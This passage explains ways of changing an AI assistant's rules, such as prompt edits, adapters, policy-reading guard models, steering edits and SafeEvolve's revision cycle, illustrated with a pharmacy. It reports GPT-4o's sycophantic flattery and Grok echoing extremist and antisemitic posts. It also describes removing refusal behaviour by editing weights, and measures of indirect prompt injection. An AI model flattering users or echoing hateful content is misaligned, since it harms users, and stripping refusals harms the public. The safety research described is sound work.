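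Developers can undo a change more easily if they have kept it separate from others. If they train a new rule into the weights on Monday and a friendlier tone on Wednesday, reloading Sunday's weights removes both. If they instead train the rule as its own LoRA adapter, they can remove it alone, although they would still have to test the friendlier assistant without it.

When the review ends, the staff have to remove the ban and supply the new figures, whichever approach enforced the ban. The simplest way to supply them is through the medicines database.

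### The time to make a change and the time to check it

Suppose editing the prompt takes five minutes, writing examples and fine-tuning on them takes ten hours, and after either change the staff need two hours to run their test questions and read the answers. Editing the prompt is 120 times as fast as fine-tuning before testing, but only about six times as fast once testing is included (125 minutes compared with 720). If the first attempt fails, the staff have to test again.

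Finding a fault through customer use can take much longer. With ten dosing questions a day, a fault that affects 1% of the answers could go unnoticed for 30 days, even if somebody read every answer.

A fault in ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how these delays add up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm, though it gives no measurements. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

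The prompt edit was faster than the rollback, but the rollback was also fast because the old weights already existed. Training a corrected model would have taken longer than either. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced plans to refine both the training methods and the system prompts.

OpenAI missed the fault before release, and finding it took longer than applying the first remedy. The update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the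 update, a decision it later called wrong. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other test results are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

A pharmacy that could change its prompt in seconds would have the same problem if its test questions covered only refusals. It might learn weeks later from a complaint that the new sentence in the prompt had also stopped the assistant from warning customers about side effects.

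### Quick edits that did harm

Anyone who can correct a prompt in minutes can break it just as quickly. This happened to Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduces, somebody made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about unrelated topics.

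xAI reversed the change and said that it had bypassed the company's review process. It announced three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier change in February, when an employee added an unapproved instruction that briefly made Grok censor some sources critical of Musk and President Trump.

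The new controls did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. On the night of 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to its input. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. Engineers tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which made it echo extremist posts.

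The instruction about tone sounds harmless, and a reviewer could easily have approved it. It caused trouble only in combination with hateful posts, so the company would have had to test the prompt on such posts, not just read it, to catch the fault.

Publishing the prompts didn't expose the fault either. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. The company updated that history by hand, and he suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. For the pharmacy, this means logging the complete text the model receives, since a program can add instructions that aren't in the prompt file.

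Accounts of the cause differ. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to an earlier edit, made over the 4 July weekend, to Grok's public instructions that told the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk also blamed the underlying model. In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that the model itself contained too much "garbage". If he was right, quick edits could not make up for poor training in this case, though xAI published no experiment that separates the two causes.

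After the July failure, xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies. It also added more monitoring and checks before release. Its later safety framework (xAI, 2026) lists safety training, system prompts and filters as safeguards to use together, alongside real-time monitoring and tracking of public comments on X. The framework describes the company's plans, so it isn't evidence of how well these controls work.

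### Guards that read a written policy

A mistake in the main model's prompt can change everything the model writes. An operator can limit that risk by putting the changeable rule in a guard model, where a mistake can only block acceptable answers or let bad ones through. But most guards learn a fixed policy in training, so changing the policy requires retraining them.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights, to avoid this retraining. The operator supplies a policy and a text to classify. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a label together with that reasoning. The operator can rewrite the policy at any time without changing the model's weights. The models are plug-and-play but not training-free, because OpenAI trained them to interpret policies.

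OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. Both versions did better than gpt-5-thinking, one of the company's strongest general models at the time, but each got fewer than half of the items completely right. An operator with a single short policy might see much better results.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons about each text, so dedicated training may be worthwhile for complex risks. It adds that this reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI's own systems use smaller, faster classifiers to select which content to examine this way.

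Neither limit is serious for the pharmacy, which has no labelled examples and could send the guard only the conversations that mention the drug. The staff could write a policy under which the guard flags any draft that states or implies a dose of that drug, and passes drafts about side effects, storage and other medicines. When the review ends, they could change the policy to flag only doses that differ from the new guidance. They would need to include the correct figures and test the guard again, because comparing two doses is a different task from detecting one.

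### Moving to a new model

An operator can copy a prompt or a policy to a new model unchanged, but an engineer has to recompute a steering vector by running the examples through the new model. Even if two models' activations contain the same number of values, separate training runs give those values different meanings, so a direction that represents refusal in one model may represent nothing in particular in the other.

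The method's settings may not transfer either. Si and colleagues used settings for SEA, such as the number of layers to edit, that had worked on Llama-2-7B. The version of SEA for reducing bias raised accuracy on the social bias benchmark BBQ from 46.1% to 48.4% for that model and from 86.7% to 89.3% for Mistral-7B. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 72.6% and almost ruined the model's writing. The truthfulness version raised Llama-2-7B's score on one measure from 31.5% to 33.4% but made no real difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Retuning the settings might give better results, but it takes time while the operator is trying to switch models.

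Methods that adjust next-token scores can also have opposite effects on different models. ROSE, one such method, raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 67.5% to 82.5%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 90.5% to 83%.

Prompts are easier to move between models, but their effects can also change. The system prompt that raised over-refusal by 51 percentage points on Llama-2-7B raised it by only five on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The staff could not have known this without testing the prompt on the newer model.

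Developers who change models can reuse their fine-tuning examples but must repeat the training. An adapter consists of corrections to one particular set of weights, so even a new model of the same shape needs its own adapter. A certificate for a safe update, like those that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute, also applies only to the model it was computed for. The program rule needs the least attention of the measures in the pharmacy's list, because the database rejects the look-up whichever model requests it.

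### Fine-tuning after a built-in steering edit

The operator or a customer can also change the underlying model without a new release by fine-tuning it further. Guan and colleagues found that DPO's protection can weaken badly after harmless training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* whether steering lasts any longer when an engineer builds it into the weights.

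Building it in is possible for projection, which is a linear operation. If $W$ is a table of weights that writes to the model's running sum and $d$ is a direction of length one, the engineer replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top} W$$

where $a = 1$ removes everything that $W$ writes along $d$, and a smaller $a$ removes part of it. Reversing the sign strengthens the direction instead. The edited model then behaves as if somebody were steering it, with no extra work during each run.

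Glass and colleagues made two such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One removed the tendency to refuse, and the other made answers shorter. They then gave the models ordinary further training, either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or reinforcement learning with a reward model. They measured how much of each edit's effect remained. For refusals, the measure is

$$P = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{trained}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

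where each $R$ is the refusal rate at that stage. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests at first, 1% after the edit and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so $P = 0.45/0.95 \approx 0.47$, and a little less than half of the effect remained.

| Average of five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
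| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid most of the edit to refusals, although only about one in a thousand of its training answers was a refusal. It usually left the answers short, perhaps because few of its examples encouraged longer ones. But the results varied between models, and in SOLAR-10.7B both behaviours returned completely. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also used different data, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning undoes less of the edits.

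More surprisingly, further training reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights in every run, even where the behaviour had come back. To see how this can happen, suppose a model refuses when $r_d + k\,r_e$ is greater than 1, where $r_d$ and $r_e$ are the readings along two directions. For a harmful request, let $r_d = 2$, $r_e = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, so the total is 2.2 and the model refuses. The edit sets $r_d$ to zero, the total falls to 0.2, and the model complies. If later training then raises $k$ to 1.2, the total is 1.2 and the model refuses again, with $r_d$ still at zero. Glass and colleagues did not identify how the behaviour came back in their models, but they expect that steering along the old direction might no longer work.

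Finding the edit intact in the weights doesn't confirm that the rule still holds, so Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour after any further training. If the operator can steer the model during each run, they prefer steering to a built-in edit, because an engineer can recompute the steering vector after training.

These experiments removed a safety behaviour that the models already had, and the later training restored it. They didn't test an edit that adds a safeguard. Such an edit might last longer if the later data rarely conflicts with it, or disappear quickly if the data often does. The pharmacy's old conversations would often conflict with it, because they are full of dosing advice for the drug.

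### Revising the rules and the model together

Si and colleagues suggest that an operator can also use the refusals and explanations a prompt produces as training examples for fine-tuning. The prompt handles the urgent problem while the operator collects data for fine-tuning, which takes longer.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, turn this into a regular cycle for agents. Their system has a safety prompt and a bank of "skills", which are short written procedures that the program retrieves when they suit a task. One skill, for example, tells the agent to treat text from a web page as evidence and to keep following the user's request. After a round of tasks, another language model studies the failures and proposes a change to a single component. The program runs the old version $H$ and the new version $H'$ on the same tasks and accepts the change only if

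$$J(H') \ge J(H) + \delta$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\delta$ is the required improvement. The change must also not make safety, ordinary task completion or the quality of the agent's actions worse. The system stores each accepted change with its evidence and the information needed to reverse it. In one run, the bank grew from 26 skills to 47.

Training also changes the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs first teaches the model to use the skills, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks safely. Mao and colleagues also tested the skills without any training, and tested reinforcement learning without the skills, so readers can see what each part contributes. In the table, the attacks are indirect prompt injections, and the harm score measures how fully the agent carries out harmful requests, from 0 to 100.

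| Version | Qwen3.5-4B: attack success | Harm score | Ordinary tasks completed | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Harm score | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 56.5 | 59.8% | 13.4% | 35.0 | 44.3% |
| Revised skills only | 0.9% | 16.8 | 65.0% | 2.0% | 15.2 | 49.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.8% | 63.8 | 30.9% | 9.8% | 57.1 | 41.2% |
| Skills and training | 0.8% | 12.3 | 61.9% | 2.4% | 15.5 | 60.8% |

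The skills alone produced most of the gain in safety. On Qwen3.5-4B, they accounted for about 90% of the drop in the harm score, and adding training made the agent slightly safer but slightly less useful. On Qwen3-4B, adding training barely changed either safety measure, but the agent completed many more ordinary tasks. It also refused 72% of harmful requests, compared with 23% with the skills alone. Training seems to have helped this model act on instructions it had previously followed poorly.

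Reinforcement learning on its own made both models more willing to carry out harmful requests. That result comes from one reward and one training method, however, and on Qwen3-4B both supervised fine-tuning and DPO roughly halved the harm score. The experiments used small models and fixed attacks, but they are still good evidence that an operator can use both written rules and training, and that the benefit of adding training depends on the model.

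Mao and colleagues also moved the prompt and skills from Qwen3.5-4B to other models without further training. The skills helped another 4-billion-weight model most. A 1.7-billion-weight model gained little, probably because it couldn't follow the procedures reliably. An 8-billion-weight model became safer but sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack. The written rules therefore transferred better than a steering vector could, but an operator would need to check their effect on each model.

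Training a model to use a set of rules also makes it harder to change the model and the rules separately. If an operator restores an earlier version of the rules after the model has trained with a newer one, nobody will have tested that combination, so it makes sense to number and store the rules and weights as a pair. The pharmacy could reduce this problem by training the model only on the part of the rules that is unlikely to change. The training examples could teach the assistant to refer customers to a pharmacist whenever the current rules list a drug as under review. Each example would list a different drug. The name of the drug actually under review would then stay in the prompt, where staff can delete it later.
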